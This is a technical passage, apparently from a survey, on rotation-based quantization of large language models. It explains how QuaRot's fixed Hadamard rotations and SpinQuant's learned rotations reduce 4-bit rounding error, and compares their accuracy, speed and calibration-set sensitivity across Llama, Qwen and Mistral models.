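| Queries and keys, within each head | H₁₂₈ on the queries, online | H₁₂₈ᵀ, from the same rotation of the keys, online | about 57,000 |
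| MLP hidden vector | H₁₁₀₀₈, online | H₁₁₀₀₈ᵀ, merged into W_down | about 2 million |

The rotation Q is a 4,096×4,096 Hadamard matrix with random sign flips. It spreads out the inputs to five of the seven matrices: the query, key and value matrices and the MLP's two input matrices. W_o and W_down take their inputs from inside the blocks, where Q has no effect.

The value rotation works because attention weights mix tokens, whereas W_v and W_o mix coordinates. If X holds the normalized stream vectors and P_h the attention weights of head h, the head adds P_h·X·W_v⁽ʰ⁾·W_o⁽ʰ⁾ to the stream. The two weight matrices are adjacent in this product, so QuaRot can insert H₁₂₈·H₁₂₈ᵀ between them and merge one factor into each. The cached values are then rotated as well, with no extra computation at inference.

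W_o receives the outputs of all 32 heads as one vector, which is rounded with a single step size. A head with unusually large outputs would still set that step size for the others, so QuaRot also mixes the heads. This rotation cannot go into W_v, because each head has its own attention weights, and mixing the values before attention would apply one head's weights to another head's values. QuaRot therefore applies H₃₂ ⊗ I online, after attention, which combines each coordinate with the same coordinate in the other heads. Together with the rotation within each head, this makes a complete Hadamard transform, since (I ⊗ H₁₂₈)(H₃₂ ⊗ I) = H₄₀₉₆. The online part takes 5 additions per coordinate instead of the 12 of a full transform.

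### Why position encoding prevents merging

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. Rotating both by the same matrix H leaves the score unchanged, since qH(kH)ᵀ = qHHᵀkᵀ = qkᵀ. However, H cannot be merged into the query and key matrices, because rotary position encoding (RoPE) is applied between these matrices and the dot product. RoPE divides a head's 128 coordinates into 64 pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A merged H would act before RoPE, and the two copies of H would cancel only if H commuted with RoPE, which it does not.

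A Hadamard matrix does not commute with RoPE, even on a single pair of dimensions. Suppose the query is (1, 0), the key is (0, 1), and RoPE rotates the query by 90 degrees but leaves the key unchanged. The query becomes (0, 1), so the score is 1. If H₂ is applied before RoPE, the query becomes (0.71, 0.71) and then (−0.71, 0.71), the key becomes (0.71, −0.71), and the score is −1. If H₂ is applied after RoPE, both vectors become (0.71, −0.71) and the score is still 1.

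Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Variance Optimality Is Not Enough*, proved that when RoPE turns every pair of coordinates at a different rate, the only orthogonal matrices that commute with it are those that rotate each pair separately. Such a rotation can go into the weights, but it spreads a large value over only two coordinates. They tested pairwise rotation on Llama 3.2 3B in W4A4KV4. Perplexity was 10.11 with the online Hadamard rotation, 10.58 with no rotation of queries and keys, and 10.60 with the pairwise rotation. A better way of choosing the angles recovered about a third of the difference between no rotation and the Hadamard rotation. On three other models, the first version of the pairwise rotation gave perplexities 0.05 to 1.33 higher than the Hadamard rotation.

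The model could instead cache the keys before RoPE, but it would then have to undo the rotation and apply RoPE to every cached key for each new query. With caching after RoPE, it rotates only the newest token's query and key. QuaRot keeps the queries at 16 bits and dequantizes the cached keys and values before using them.

### The rotation before the down-projection

The input to the down-projection, W_down, has the most extreme values in the layer. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured the crest factors of all linear-layer inputs in five models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families. Before rotation, the average crest factor was 27–47 for the down-projection input and 7.5–26 for the others. At 4 bits, 93–98% of the down-projection input's values rounded to zero, and these held 19–31% of the vector's squared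 length. After a full Hadamard rotation, every input had a crest factor between 3.5 and 3.9, about the same as for Gaussian numbers. Only about a fifth of the down-projection input's values then rounded to zero, and these held 0.5% of the squared length.

QuaRot computes this rotation online because the nonlinearity prevents it from being merged into the preceding matrices. The down-projection absorbs the inverse on one side and the stream rotation on the other, becoming HᵀW_downQ. Of the online steps, this rotation takes the most computation. Its size, 11,008, is not a power of two, so the fast algorithm covers only the factor of 64 in 11,008 = 64 × 172. The rotation still takes only 2 million operations, about 4% of the 45 million multiplications in W_down. An unstructured rotation of that size would need 121 million, nearly three times as many as W_down.

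### Accuracy on Llama 2

After rotating a model, Ashkboos and colleagues quantize its weights with GPTQ, using 128 calibration sequences from WikiText-2. Each token's activations share one step size, chosen to cover 90% of the range up to their largest value, and values outside that range are clipped. In the key-value cache, each group of 128 values has its own step size and offset. On one A100 GPU, rotating Llama 2 70B takes 5 minutes and GPTQ takes another 2 hours. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity and average accuracy in percent on six zero-shot tasks. Each bit width applies to the weights, activations and cache, and RTN means that the weights were quantized by rounding to nearest.

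| Model | 16 bits | QuaRot, GPTQ, 4 bits | QuaRot, RTN, 4 bits | QuaRot, RTN, 6 bits | QuaRot, RTN, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 / 69.8 | 6.10 / 65.6 | 8.37 / 58.3 | 5.56 / 69.4 | 5.50 / 69.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 / 72.6 | 5.40 / 69.8 | 6.09 / 67.2 | 4.95 / 72.6 | 4.90 / 72.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 / 77.1 | 3.79 / 76.0 | 4.14 / 73.6 | 3.36 / 77.2 | 3.33 / 77.2 |

At 4 bits, with round-to-nearest for the weights, QuaRot had a perplexity of 8.37 on the 7B model. Two earlier methods did far worse with the same rounding: SmoothQuant had 83.12, and OmniQuant, which learns its scaling factors and clipping ranges, had 14.26. QUIK, which keeps 256 outlier coordinates at higher precision, used GPTQ and reached 8.87. Atom also keeps outliers at higher precision and gives each group of 128 numbers its own step. It had 6.03 on the 7B model, compared with 5.93 for QuaRot with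 the same groups, and both had 5.26 on the 13B model.

At 8 bits, QuaRot loses almost no accuracy. Without GPTQ, it also needs no calibration data. A random Hadamard matrix does not depend on the model's activations, so QuaRot, unlike SmoothQuant, does not have to measure which coordinates are outliers.

At 4 bits, the activations account for most of the remaining loss. In separate tests on the 7B model, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.51 with only the cache at 4 bits, to 5.60 with only the weights, and to 5.94 with only the activations, which were not clipped in this test. The cache can use fewer bits, though keys are more sensitive than values. Perplexity was 5.75 with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, but 8.06 with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values.

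### What the gap between round-to-nearest and GPTQ means

Rotation reduces error by making the weights more even, while GPTQ does so by making their rounding errors partly cancel in the output.

At 8 bits, rounding errors are so small that correcting them makes no practical difference. At 4 bits, replacing round-to-nearest with GPTQ improves accuracy by 7.4 points for the 7B model and 2.4 points for the 70B model. GPTQ's calibration text comes from the training split of the dataset used to measure perplexity, so the perplexity results may overstate its benefit. Accuracy also improves on other tasks, which suggests that most of the benefit is real.

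Jokar warns that a transform looks better when tested with plain rounding, because some of the errors it removes are ones GPTQ would have repaired anyway. In the 4-bit weight-only tests, this holds for two of the three models. Rotation lowered the 70B model's perplexity by 0.79 with plain rounding and by 0.46 with GPTQ, and the 13B results are similar. On the 7B model, rotation lowered perplexity by only 0.23 with plain rounding but by 2.65 with GPTQ, because GPTQ without rotation had done unusually badly there, worse than plain rounding.

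### Speed and memory

Ashkboos and colleagues timed single transformer blocks on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, because the whole model did not fit at large batch sizes. With prompts of 2,048 tokens, QuaRot sped up a block of Llama 2 7B by a factor of 1.97 to 2.16 over 16-bit inference, and a block of the 70B model by a factor of 3.16 to 3.33. Peak memory during generation fell by a factor of 3.6 to 3.75 for the 7B model and about 3.9 for the 70B model.

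During generation, the 4-bit version can be slower than the 16-bit one. With 2,047 tokens in the cache, the 7B model's attention step took 1.16 milliseconds for a single sequence at 4 bits and 0.71 at 16 bits, because rounding and rotating added more time than the smaller cache saved. The 4-bit version was faster only for batches of 16 or more sequences. At 32, it took 1.25 milliseconds instead of 2.10.

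Rotation also saves time indirectly, by making a single step size per token accurate enough. With a separate step size for each small group of values, the chip has to rescale partial sums on general-purpose units during the multiplication, instead of rescaling each result once at the end. According to Jokar, one operation on an A100's general-purpose units takes about as long as fifty 4-bit multiplications on its matrix units. But smaller groups improve accuracy, and groups of 64 lowered QuaRot's perplexity on the 7B model from 6.10 to 5.88.

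These speedups depend on hardware that multiplies 4-bit integers. Nvidia's A100 does this in its matrix units, but the newer H100 does not, and the later Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers instead. QuaRot's timings therefore do not carry over directly to newer data-center chips.

### The cost of the online transforms

On the RTX 3090, the online Hadamard step added 1–7% to the time of the 4-bit down-projection for a single sequence. For matrices the size of W_o, it added 9–11% in the 7B and 70B models and 19% in the 13B model, whose width of 5,120 is not a power of two. *QUAD* (2025) reports a more serious problem in Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, neither of which has a power-of-two number of heads. In its tests, the online transform after attention made the quantized versions slower than the 16-bit originals.

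The standard algorithm for the Hadamard transform repeatedly replaces pairs of numbers by their sum and difference. It needs few operations, but it cannot use a chip's matrix units, and the processor's threads must keep exchanging intermediate results. *HadaCore* (Agarwal, Astra and colleagues, 2024) works with blocks of 16 numbers instead of pairs. It transforms 256 numbers by arranging them in a 16×16 grid and multiplying the grid by H₁₆ along one direction and then the other. This takes at least twice as many operations, but the matrix units run about eight times as fast as the general-purpose ones.

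HadaCore was typically 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as the best earlier program on an A100 and 1.0 to 1.3 times as fast on an H100, with peaks of about 3.5 times. Transforming 1,024 vectors of 4,096 coordinates took 8.4 microseconds on the A100. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, for Llama 2 7B at 8 bits, dense rotations in 16-bit arithmetic could raise the computation in the linear layers to 110% of the original model's, canceling the gain from quantization.

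With a fast algorithm, much of the transform's remaining time goes to moving data. *RobuQ* (2025), which quantizes image-generating transformers, reports that the transform is limited mainly by memory speed and typically takes 5–10% as long as the associated matrix operations. Newer programs therefore rotate and round the numbers before writing them back to memory. Jokar cites measurements in which QuaRot's three separate transforms caused nearly four times the slowdown of five transforms fused with rounding (0.26× versus 0.07×). *LIRQuant* (2026) keeps two online rotations, at the same places as QuaRot's query–key and down-projection steps, and combines transform, rounding and packing in one program. *OScaR* (2026) similarly fuses HadaCore's method with the processing of keys for the cache.

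The transforms add more overhead on chips built only for low-precision inference. Rotation happens before rounding, so it needs floating-point adders, which use 25.9 times as much power as a 4-bit integer multiplier in the design described in *LightRot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Even with the fast algorithm, rotation added more than 35.7% to the energy use of a Llama 2 7B layer. *LightRot* reduces this by rotating groups of 128 coordinates separately. With one rounding step size per token, these smaller rotations raised perplexity from 6.11 to 7.24, but with a separate step size for each group, they lowered it from 5.87 to 5.80. Smaller rotations keep an outlier within its group, where it does little harm if no other group shares its step size.

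### Small models and Llama 3

On Llama 2, accuracy fell by 4.2 points for the 7B model, 2.8 for the 13B and 1.1 for the 70B. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, lost 6.8 points. Perplexity on the three Llama 2 models did not follow the same trend, rising by 12%, 11% and 14% from smallest to largest.

Llama 3 is much harder to quantize than Llama 2, so model size is not the only factor. An appendix to the QuaRot paper reports that quantization raised Llama 3's perplexity from 6.14 to 8.16 on the 8B model and from 2.86 to 6.66 on the 70B model. The quantized 70B model predicted text worse than the unquantized 8B model, although it needs about twice as much memory. The 70B model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 79.9% to 69.2%. Quantizing in groups of 128 lowered the perplexities to 7.36 and 5.51 for the 8B and 70B models. Ashkboos and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 is more sensitive to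 quantization but do not investigate why.

Perplexity can also hide what a model has lost. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded only the activations of four rotated models to 4 bits and tested the models on factual questions without reference text. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while the number of correct answers fell by 10–23%. Each model lost 43–51% of the correct answers that none of the other three gave. Three of the four lost only 6–9% of those that all the others gave. Random noise of similar size removed the same kind of fact, so rare knowledge seems vulnerable to any disturbance of the activations, rather than to rotation in particular.

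### The fixed Hadamard rotation in 2025 and 2026

QuaRot has become a standard baseline and component. *Activation Denoising* (2026) applies QuaRot's rotation by default before comparing ways of rounding weights. Learning a replacement for that rotation took 33 minutes to about two hours per model, for models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Jokar notes that Nvidia's model optimizer and the quantization toolkit of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, both include fast Hadamard transforms.

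Some learned rotations are more accurate than a fixed Hadamard rotation, but others are less accurate. *ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, 2026) compared several methods on Llama 3 70B in W4A4KV4, with GPTQ for the weights. Perplexity was 6.04 with the fixed Hadamard rotation. The learned rotations in SpinQuant and ThinQuant lowered it to 5.05 and 5.63, but those in DartQuant raised it to 7.55. All three learned methods still use random Hadamard matrices for the online steps, where an arbitrary learned matrix would be slow to apply.

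Makni and colleagues found a large loss with the fixed rotation on Llama 3.1 405B, with the cache at 16 bits. Perplexity rose from 1.44 to 5.82 with GPTQ and to 3.48 with GPTAQ, which also corrects for errors that earlier layers introduce into a layer's input. With ThinQuant's learned rotation, perplexity was 3.10 with GPTQ and 2.97 with GPTAQ. Better rounding therefore made up for much of the fixed rotation's weakness.

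How the Hadamard matrix is built can matter more than whether the rotation is learned. QuaRot's code supports only certain widths, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that 10 of 42 popular open models have at least one unsupported width. One is Qwen3-4B, whose down-projection takes 9,728 inputs. Rotating these inputs in 19 separate blocks of 512 left a crest factor of 7.0, about twice the usual value after rotation. A full-width matrix can be built as the Kronecker product of Hadamard matrices of sizes 76 and 128, and it has about the same overhead when applied to 256 or more tokens.

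With the activations at 4 bits, the block rotation gave this model a perplexity of 10.29, up from 7.90 before quantization. Learning the other rotations while keeping the blocks lowered perplexity to 9.73, and the full-width Hadamard matrix lowered it to 8.67 with no learning. Over three random choices of signs, the full-width matrix also reduced the points lost on trivia questions from 11.2 to 6.0.

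## SpinQuant: learning the rotation

QuaRot picks the signs of its main rotation at random and doesn't optimize them. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on Llama 2 7B and found that, at 4 bits, average accuracy on eight zero-shot reasoning tasks varied by up to 13 points, and by up to 6 points among random Hadamard matrices. Their method, SpinQuant, therefore keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the rotation under which the quantized model predicts text best.

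### Why equivalent models round differently

The rotated versions are equivalent before quantization and differ only in the numbers that the quantizer rounds. The rounding error depends on how the rotation combines a vector's entries. For the earlier example of the vector (16, 1, −1, 1) and the 4×4 Hadamard matrix, there are 16 ways to flip signs before applying the matrix. Eight of them produce three entries of size 8.5 and one of 6.5, with a squared error of 0.18 at 4 bits. The other eight produce one entry of size 9.5 and three of 7.5. The step is then 9.5/7, or about 1.36, so each 7.5 becomes 8.14 and the squared error is 1.24. Every choice of signs improves on the error of 3 without a rotation, but half of them leave nearly seven times as much error as the other half.

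Outlier dimensions combine in a similar way. A Hadamard rotation multiplies each outlier by ±1/√d and adds it to every new coordinate. If N outliers of equal size contribute to a coordinate with the same sign, their sum is N times a single contribution, and its square is N² times as large. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) derives bounds that grow with N² for a fixed Hadamard matrix but only with N when the signs are random. Random signs make it unlikely that all N contributions share a sign, but they still partly align, by an amount that varies from draw to draw.

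A bad draw probably also hurts many layers in the same way instead of averaging out, because one rotation serves the entire residual stream and the outlier dimensions keep their positions from layer to layer. The type of rotation matters too. When Ashkboos and colleagues replaced QuaRot's Hadamard matrix with an unstructured random rotation, perplexity rose from 6.10 to 7.45 on Llama 2 7B and from 3.79 to 4.07 on the 70B model. In *DFRot*, Xiang and Zhang (2024) trace this gap to a few tokens with massive activations.

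### Four rotations, two of them learned

SpinQuant uses four kinds of rotation, which Liu and colleagues call R₁ to R₄. The sizes in the table are for Llama 2 7B.

| Rotation | What it rotates | Size | How SpinQuant chooses it | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | residual stream | 4,096, one for the whole model | learned | none |
| R₂ | values, within each head | 128, one per layer | learned | none |
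| R₃ | queries and keys, within each head | 128 | fixed Hadamard | online |
| R₄ | MLP hidden vector | 11,008 | fixed Hadamard | online |

All four rotations have counterparts in QuaRot. SpinQuant leaves out QuaRot's online transform across attention heads. It learns only R₁ and R₂, the rotations it can merge into the weights. Together, they have about 0.26% as many entries as the model has weights.

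A simpler version of SpinQuant uses only R₁ and R₂, so existing inference software can run it without changes. This version is enough for 8-bit activations. With 4-bit weights, Llama 3 8B scored 68.6%, compared with 69.6% for the original model, and adding the online rotations R₃ and R₄ did not improve the score. On a MacBook with an M1 Pro chip, the quantized model took 59 milliseconds per token without the online rotations and 64 with them, compared with 177 at 16 bits. The online rotations become essential at 4-bit activations, as the comparisons below show.

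### The objective and its gradient

SpinQuant looks for the rotations that minimize

L_Q(R₁, R₂ | W, X),

where L_Q is the quantized model's cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. W is the fixed weights and X the calibration text. Without quantization this loss would be the same for every rotation, and there would be nothing to learn.

Liu and colleagues show where the gradient comes from by differentiating the output of a single layer. With activations as rows, the layer multiplies x̂, the rounded version of xR, by Ŵ, the rounded version of RᵀW. A small change that keeps R orthogonal replaces R with R + RA, where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The true slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the calculation treats it as 1. The layer's output then changes by

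xR·A·Ŵ − x̂·A·RᵀW.

If nothing is rounded, x̂ = xR and Ŵ = RᵀW, so the two terms cancel, as computational invariance requires. If only the activations are rounded, the change is (xR − x̂)·A·RᵀW, so the optimizer's signal comes only from the activations' rounding errors.

### The Cayley update

Ordinary gradient descent would subtract a multiple of the gradient from R. The result would no longer be orthogonal, and the model would compute a different function. SpinQuant instead uses Cayley SGD, which Li, Fuxin and Todorovic published in 2020. Each step multiplies the current R by another rotation:

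R′ = (I − (α/2)Y)⁻¹(I + (α/2)Y)R.

Here α is the learning rate and Y is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from G, the gradient of the loss with respect to R. For a square R, Y reduces to ½(GRᵀ − RGᵀ), with the sign chosen so that the update reduces the loss.

To see why R′ is orthogonal, let B = (α/2)Y, so that Bᵀ = −B, and let C = (I − B)⁻¹(I + B). The inverse exists because (I − B)v = 0 would imply vᵀv = vᵀBv, which is zero for any skew-symmetric B, so v must be zero. Transposing C swaps the signs of B and the order of the factors, giving

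CᵀC = (I − B)(I + B)⁻¹(I − B)⁻¹(I + B).

All four factors are built from the same matrix B, so they commute, and their product is I. Therefore R′ᵀR′ = RᵀCᵀCR = RᵀR = I, and the step preserves orthogonality exactly at any learning rate.

In two dimensions, suppose R = I and αY has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Adding αY to R would give a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), which makes every vector 1.41 times as long. The Cayley update gives the matrix with the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the same rotation as in the two-dimensional example of computational invariance.

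Inverting a 4,096×4,096 matrix at every step would be slow. The algorithm avoids this by rewriting the update as R′ = R + (α/2)Y(R + R′) and repeatedly substituting its latest estimate of R′ into the right-hand side. Each step then takes about twice as long as a step of ordinary gradient descent.

Liu and colleagues start from random Hadamard matrices and run 100 optimization steps on 800 samples from WikiText-2, with a learning rate that falls linearly from 1.5 to zero. This takes 13 minutes for Llama 3.2 1B, 18 for Llama 3.2 3B, 30 for Llama 3 8B, 25 for Llama 2 7B and about 3.5 hours for Llama 2 70B. GPTQ is somewhat faster on the same models, taking 20 minutes on Llama 3 8B, for example. On Llama 2 7B, perplexity fell from 6.6 after 10 steps to 6.2 after 100 and was no lower after 200. Using 128 samples instead of 800 made no difference. Later methods are faster, and Makni and colleagues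 calibrate the rotations of Llama 3 70B in under 12 minutes.

### Leaving the weights to GPTQ

Liu and colleagues trained the rotation with 4-bit activations and 16-bit weights, then rounded the rotated weights to 4 bits with GPTQ. On Llama 2 7B in W4A4, this gave an accuracy of 64.1% and a perplexity of 5.9. Training with both weights and activations at 4 bits before applying GPTQ gave worse results, 61.0% and 6.7, even though the final model has both at 4 bits.

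The likely reason is that GPTQ is too slow to run at every training step, as Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025) point out in *OptRot*, so training with quantized weights has to use round-to-nearest. The rotation then adapts partly to weight errors that GPTQ would have corrected anyway, and does less to reduce activation errors, which GPTQ does not correct.

A rotation can become specialized to one rounding procedure. Llama 2 7B reached 61.8% and a perplexity of 6.2 when the final model used round-to-nearest weights, as training apparently did too. When the rotation was trained with round-to-nearest but the final model used GPTQ, the results were slightly worse, at 61.0% and 6.7, although GPTQ is normally much better.

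Because SpinQuant's training ignores the weights, its rotation barely improves weight quantization. Gadhikar and colleagues quantized only the weights to 4 bits, using GPTQ. On Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 6.72 with QuaRot's random rotations and 6.71 with SpinQuant's learned ones. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was 10.79 and 10.73. A rotation learned from the weights alone did better on both models, at 6.64 and 10.62. When activations were also quantized to 4 bits (W4A4), however, this rotation did worse than SpinQuant's and often worse than QuaRot's. The same matrix must rotate both weights and activations, and Gadhikar and colleagues suggest that activation outliers dominate at 4 bits.

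Learning also matters less when the rounding method is stronger. *Activation Denoising* tested 100 random Hadamard rotations on Llama 3.2 1B with 3-bit weights and 16-bit activations. With GPTQ applied to all layers in parallel, perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.16 across the random rotations, and a learned rotation lowered it from 16.98 to 16.41. With GPTAQ, which corrects each layer for the errors of earlier ones, the standard deviation was 0.05, and learning lowered perplexity from 15.36 to 15.28.

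### Learned and random rotations compared

The next table shows Liu and colleagues' zero-shot accuracy results for W4A4 with a 16-bit cache. In the "random" columns, R₁ and R₂ are random Hadamard matrices.

| Model | 16 bits | R₁ and R₂ only, random | R₁ and R₂ only, learned | All four, random | All four, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.9 | 49.8 | 52.9 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
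| Mistral 7B | 71.0 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 68.4 |

Learning the rotations added 1.6 to 3.1 points on the two Llama models. Adding the fixed online rotations R₃ and R₄ helped more, by 8 to 15 points. Learned rotations of the stream evidently cannot make up for a missing rotation in front of the MLP's output matrix, where the most extreme values occur. With all four rotations in place, learning closed about 40% of the remaining gap to the 16-bit model for Llama 3.2 3B and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

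Mistral 7B's gain of 15.7 points is not typical and may not be real. The 52.7% for four rotations with random R₁ and R₂ equals the result for learned R₁ and R₂ without the online rotations, and the two entries also match with a 4-bit cache, at 52.4%. The random result implies that the online rotations added only 1.3 points on Mistral, compared with 9 to 15 on the Llama models. This pattern could come from a copying mistake in the table. If the 52.7% is correct, either the random rotation was unusually bad or Mistral is unusually sensitive to the choice of rotation.

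The starting rotation has little effect on accuracy after learning. The table below gives accuracy on Llama 2 7B with round-to-nearest weights and the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Bits | Unstructured, before | Hadamard, before | Unstructured start, after | Hadamard start, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W4A16 | 62.5 ± 0.8 | 62.4 ± 1.0 | 64.9 ± 0.4 | 64.6 ± 0.3 |
| W4A4 | 49.4 ± 2.8 | 59.0 ± 1.0 | 61.6 ± 0.4 | 61.8 ± 0.4 |
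| W4A4KV4 | 48.3 ± 2.7 | 58.7 ± 1.0 | 61.5 ± 0.8 | 61.5 ± 0.3 |

In W4A4, the Hadamard matrices are almost 10 points ahead of the unstructured rotations before learning, but the difference is only 0.2 points after learning. With 16-bit activations, the two types are equally good even before learning, so the advantage of Hadamard matrices in this model comes entirely from their effect on activations.

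Different runs of the optimizer can reach similar accuracy with different rotations. For instance, reordering the coordinates of the rotated stream changes R₁ but not the rounding error of any activation vector. Every good rotation therefore has an enormous number of equivalents, and the optimizer only needs to find one.

### How much of the 70B result is a bad draw?

In the SpinQuant paper, the method's largest advantage over QuaRot is on Llama 3 70B, which has an accuracy of 74.5% at 16 bits. In W4A4 with round-to-nearest weights, QuaRot reached 41.5% accuracy with a perplexity of 91.2, and SpinQuant reached 70.1% with a perplexity of 4.1. With GPTQ, QuaRot reached 65.4% with a perplexity of 20.4, and SpinQuant reached 69.5% with a perplexity of 5.5. Liu and colleagues attribute QuaRot's losses to the noise that a random rotation introduces.

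For GPTQ, other measurements suggest that the QuaRot run in *SpinQuant*, which gave a perplexity of 20.4, was unrepresentative. Ashkboos and colleagues had reported 6.66 for QuaRot on the same model. *FlatQuant* (2024), which introduces a competing method, reran both and found 6.60 for QuaRot and 6.21 for SpinQuant. Whether the 20.4 came from an unlucky draw or a difference in setup, it makes the benefit of learning the rotation look much larger than it usually is.

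The failure with round-to-nearest is harder to attribute to chance, because *FlatQuant* reproduced it in a rerun, with a perplexity of 55.44 for QuaRot and 7.58 for SpinQuant. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks from the same paper, with weights and activations at 4 bits.

| Model | 16 bits | QuaRot, RTN | SpinQuant, RTN | QuaRot, GPTQ | SpinQuant, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.8 | 57.7 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
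| Llama 2 13B | 72.6 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.1 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.0 | 35.4 | 65.7 | 70.5 | 71.7 |

With GPTQ, learning the rotation gains between 0.4 and 2.9 points, including 1.2 on Llama 3 70B. With round-to-nearest, the gain on Llama 3 70B is 30 points. Most of that difference therefore comes from combining a random rotation with round-to-nearest on a model that is unusually hard to quantize, and either GPTQ or a learned rotation recovers most of the loss. Two failed runs are little evidence, and they amount to a single random draw if both used the same random signs. Settling the question would require many draws on the 70B model with each rounding method.

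SpinQuant's results also depend on the setup. Its perplexity on Llama 3 70B with round-to-nearest was 4.1 in the original paper but 7.58 in the rerun, which used published rotations. If those rotations were trained with 16-bit weights, they were not adapted to round-to-nearest. The choice of activation grid matters less. On Llama 2 7B with GPTQ, allowing the grid to be asymmetric around zero raised SpinQuant's accuracy from 63.3% to 64.0%. Comparisons between papers that differ in such details can be off by almost as much as the usual benefit of learning the rotation.

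### What the learned rotation adapts to

Part of the gain from learning the rotation may come from avoiding bad random draws. In W4A4 with round-to-nearest, random Hadamard rotations of Llama 2 7B averaged 59.0% with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the learned rotation's 61.8% is 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The best of 100 normally distributed draws would typically be about 2.5 above it, so testing 100 random rotations and keeping the best would recover most of the gain in this setting. Liu and colleagues did find that the learned rotation beat the best of their random ones. In the 3-bit experiment in *Activation Denoising*, learning improved perplexity by 3.6 standard deviations with GPTQ, which is more than the best of 100 draws would normally achieve, but by only 1.6 with GPTAQ. Luck may also affect the gains of 1.6 and 2.0 points on the Llama 3 models, since a random Hadamard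 rotation can easily score a point above or below its average.

There is better evidence that the learned rotation adapts to the activations. For the vector (16, 1, −1, 1), an ideal rotation would make all four entries equal to 8.05 and remove the rounding error. No single rotation can do this for every token, but one chosen using the actual distribution of activations can do better than one chosen without it. Liu and colleagues measured the ratio of signal to quantization noise in the output of Llama 2 7B on test text. The signal had about half the energy of the noise without a rotation (−2.9 decibels), 1.2 times with a random rotation (0.9 decibels) and 4.8 times with a learned one (6.8 decibels).

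The learned rotation seems to help by moving errors to places where they do less harm, rather than by flattening the activations everywhere. A measure of outliers in individual layers would not show this benefit. The ratio improved greatly in a few layers, changed little in most and became worse in one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the optimizer prioritizes layers that strongly affect the output or that quantization damages most. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *DartQuant* that rotations trained on the model's loss did not greatly reduce the number of outliers or the rounding error in layer 20 of several models.

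The learned rotation could also overfit the calibration text, because a 4,096-dimensional rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters and the sample is small. The rotation doesn't change the 16-bit model's function, but it can shift the rounding errors in ways that suit the sample. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this. When they learned the rotation on C4, a collection of web pages, instead of WikiText-2, Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 64.3% rather than 64.1%, and its WikiText-2 perplexity was 5.9 in both cases.

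Shao and colleagues did find such an effect when they tuned rotations on three datasets and tested each rotation on all three. The effect was clearest for PTB, a collection of newspaper text.

| Model | Test text | 16-bit original | Tuned on WikiText-2 | Tuned on PTB | Tuned on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | WikiText-2 | 5.47 | 5.94 | 6.02 | 6.05 |
| | PTB | 37.91 | 45.13 | 38.24 | 44.99 |
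| | C4 | 7.26 | 8.13 | 8.13 | 8.02 |
| Llama 2 13B | WikiText-2 | 4.88 | 5.21 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| | PTB | 50.94 | 58.39 | 49.14 | 60.59 |
| | C4 | 6.73 | 7.40 | 7.41 | 7.32 |

Each rotation does best on the type of text used to tune it. The advantage is about 1 to 2% on WikiText-2 and C4, small enough for Liu and colleagues to have missed it, but about 15% on PTB. With a rotation tuned on PTB, the 13B model predicts PTB better than the 16-bit original does, which would not be possible if tuning only made rounding more accurate. Part of the advantage may come from the weight rounding, if that step used the same text as the rotation.

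*FlatQuant* reports perplexities consistent with this. With GPTQ, replacing QuaRot's rotation with SpinQuant's lowered perplexity on the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 70B by 2 to 6% on WikiText-2, but by less than 1% on C4. Only Llama 3 8B improved by similar amounts on both, 9.4% on WikiText-2 and 8.9% on C4. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that a learned rotation can improve perplexity while making a model worse at retrieval.

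Adaptation to the calibration text cannot explain all of the benefit of learning the rotation. Gadhikar and colleagues learned a rotation from the weights alone, and it still beat random Hadamard matrices at weight quantization. With round-to-nearest, SpinQuant's gains also carry over to other text. *FlatQuant* reports that C4 perplexity fell from 11.86 to 9.19 on Llama 2 7B and from 79.48 to 15.39 on Llama 3 70B. The share of the benefit that depends on the calibration text therefore seems largest where the total benefit is small, in models that GPTQ already handles well.

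## DFRot: a few tokens explain much of the difference between rotations

A random Hadamard rotation usually does better than an unstructured random rotation, known as a random orthogonal rotation. Xiang and Zhang quantized Llama 3 8B to W4A4KV4 and measured a perplexity of 8.20 with QuaRot's Hadamard rotation and 10.54 with a random orthogonal one. The two rotations reduced rounding error almost equally on most tokens, and Xiang and Zhang traced the difference in perplexity to the few tokens that carry massive activations. Their method, DFRot, adjusts the rotation to account for those tokens.

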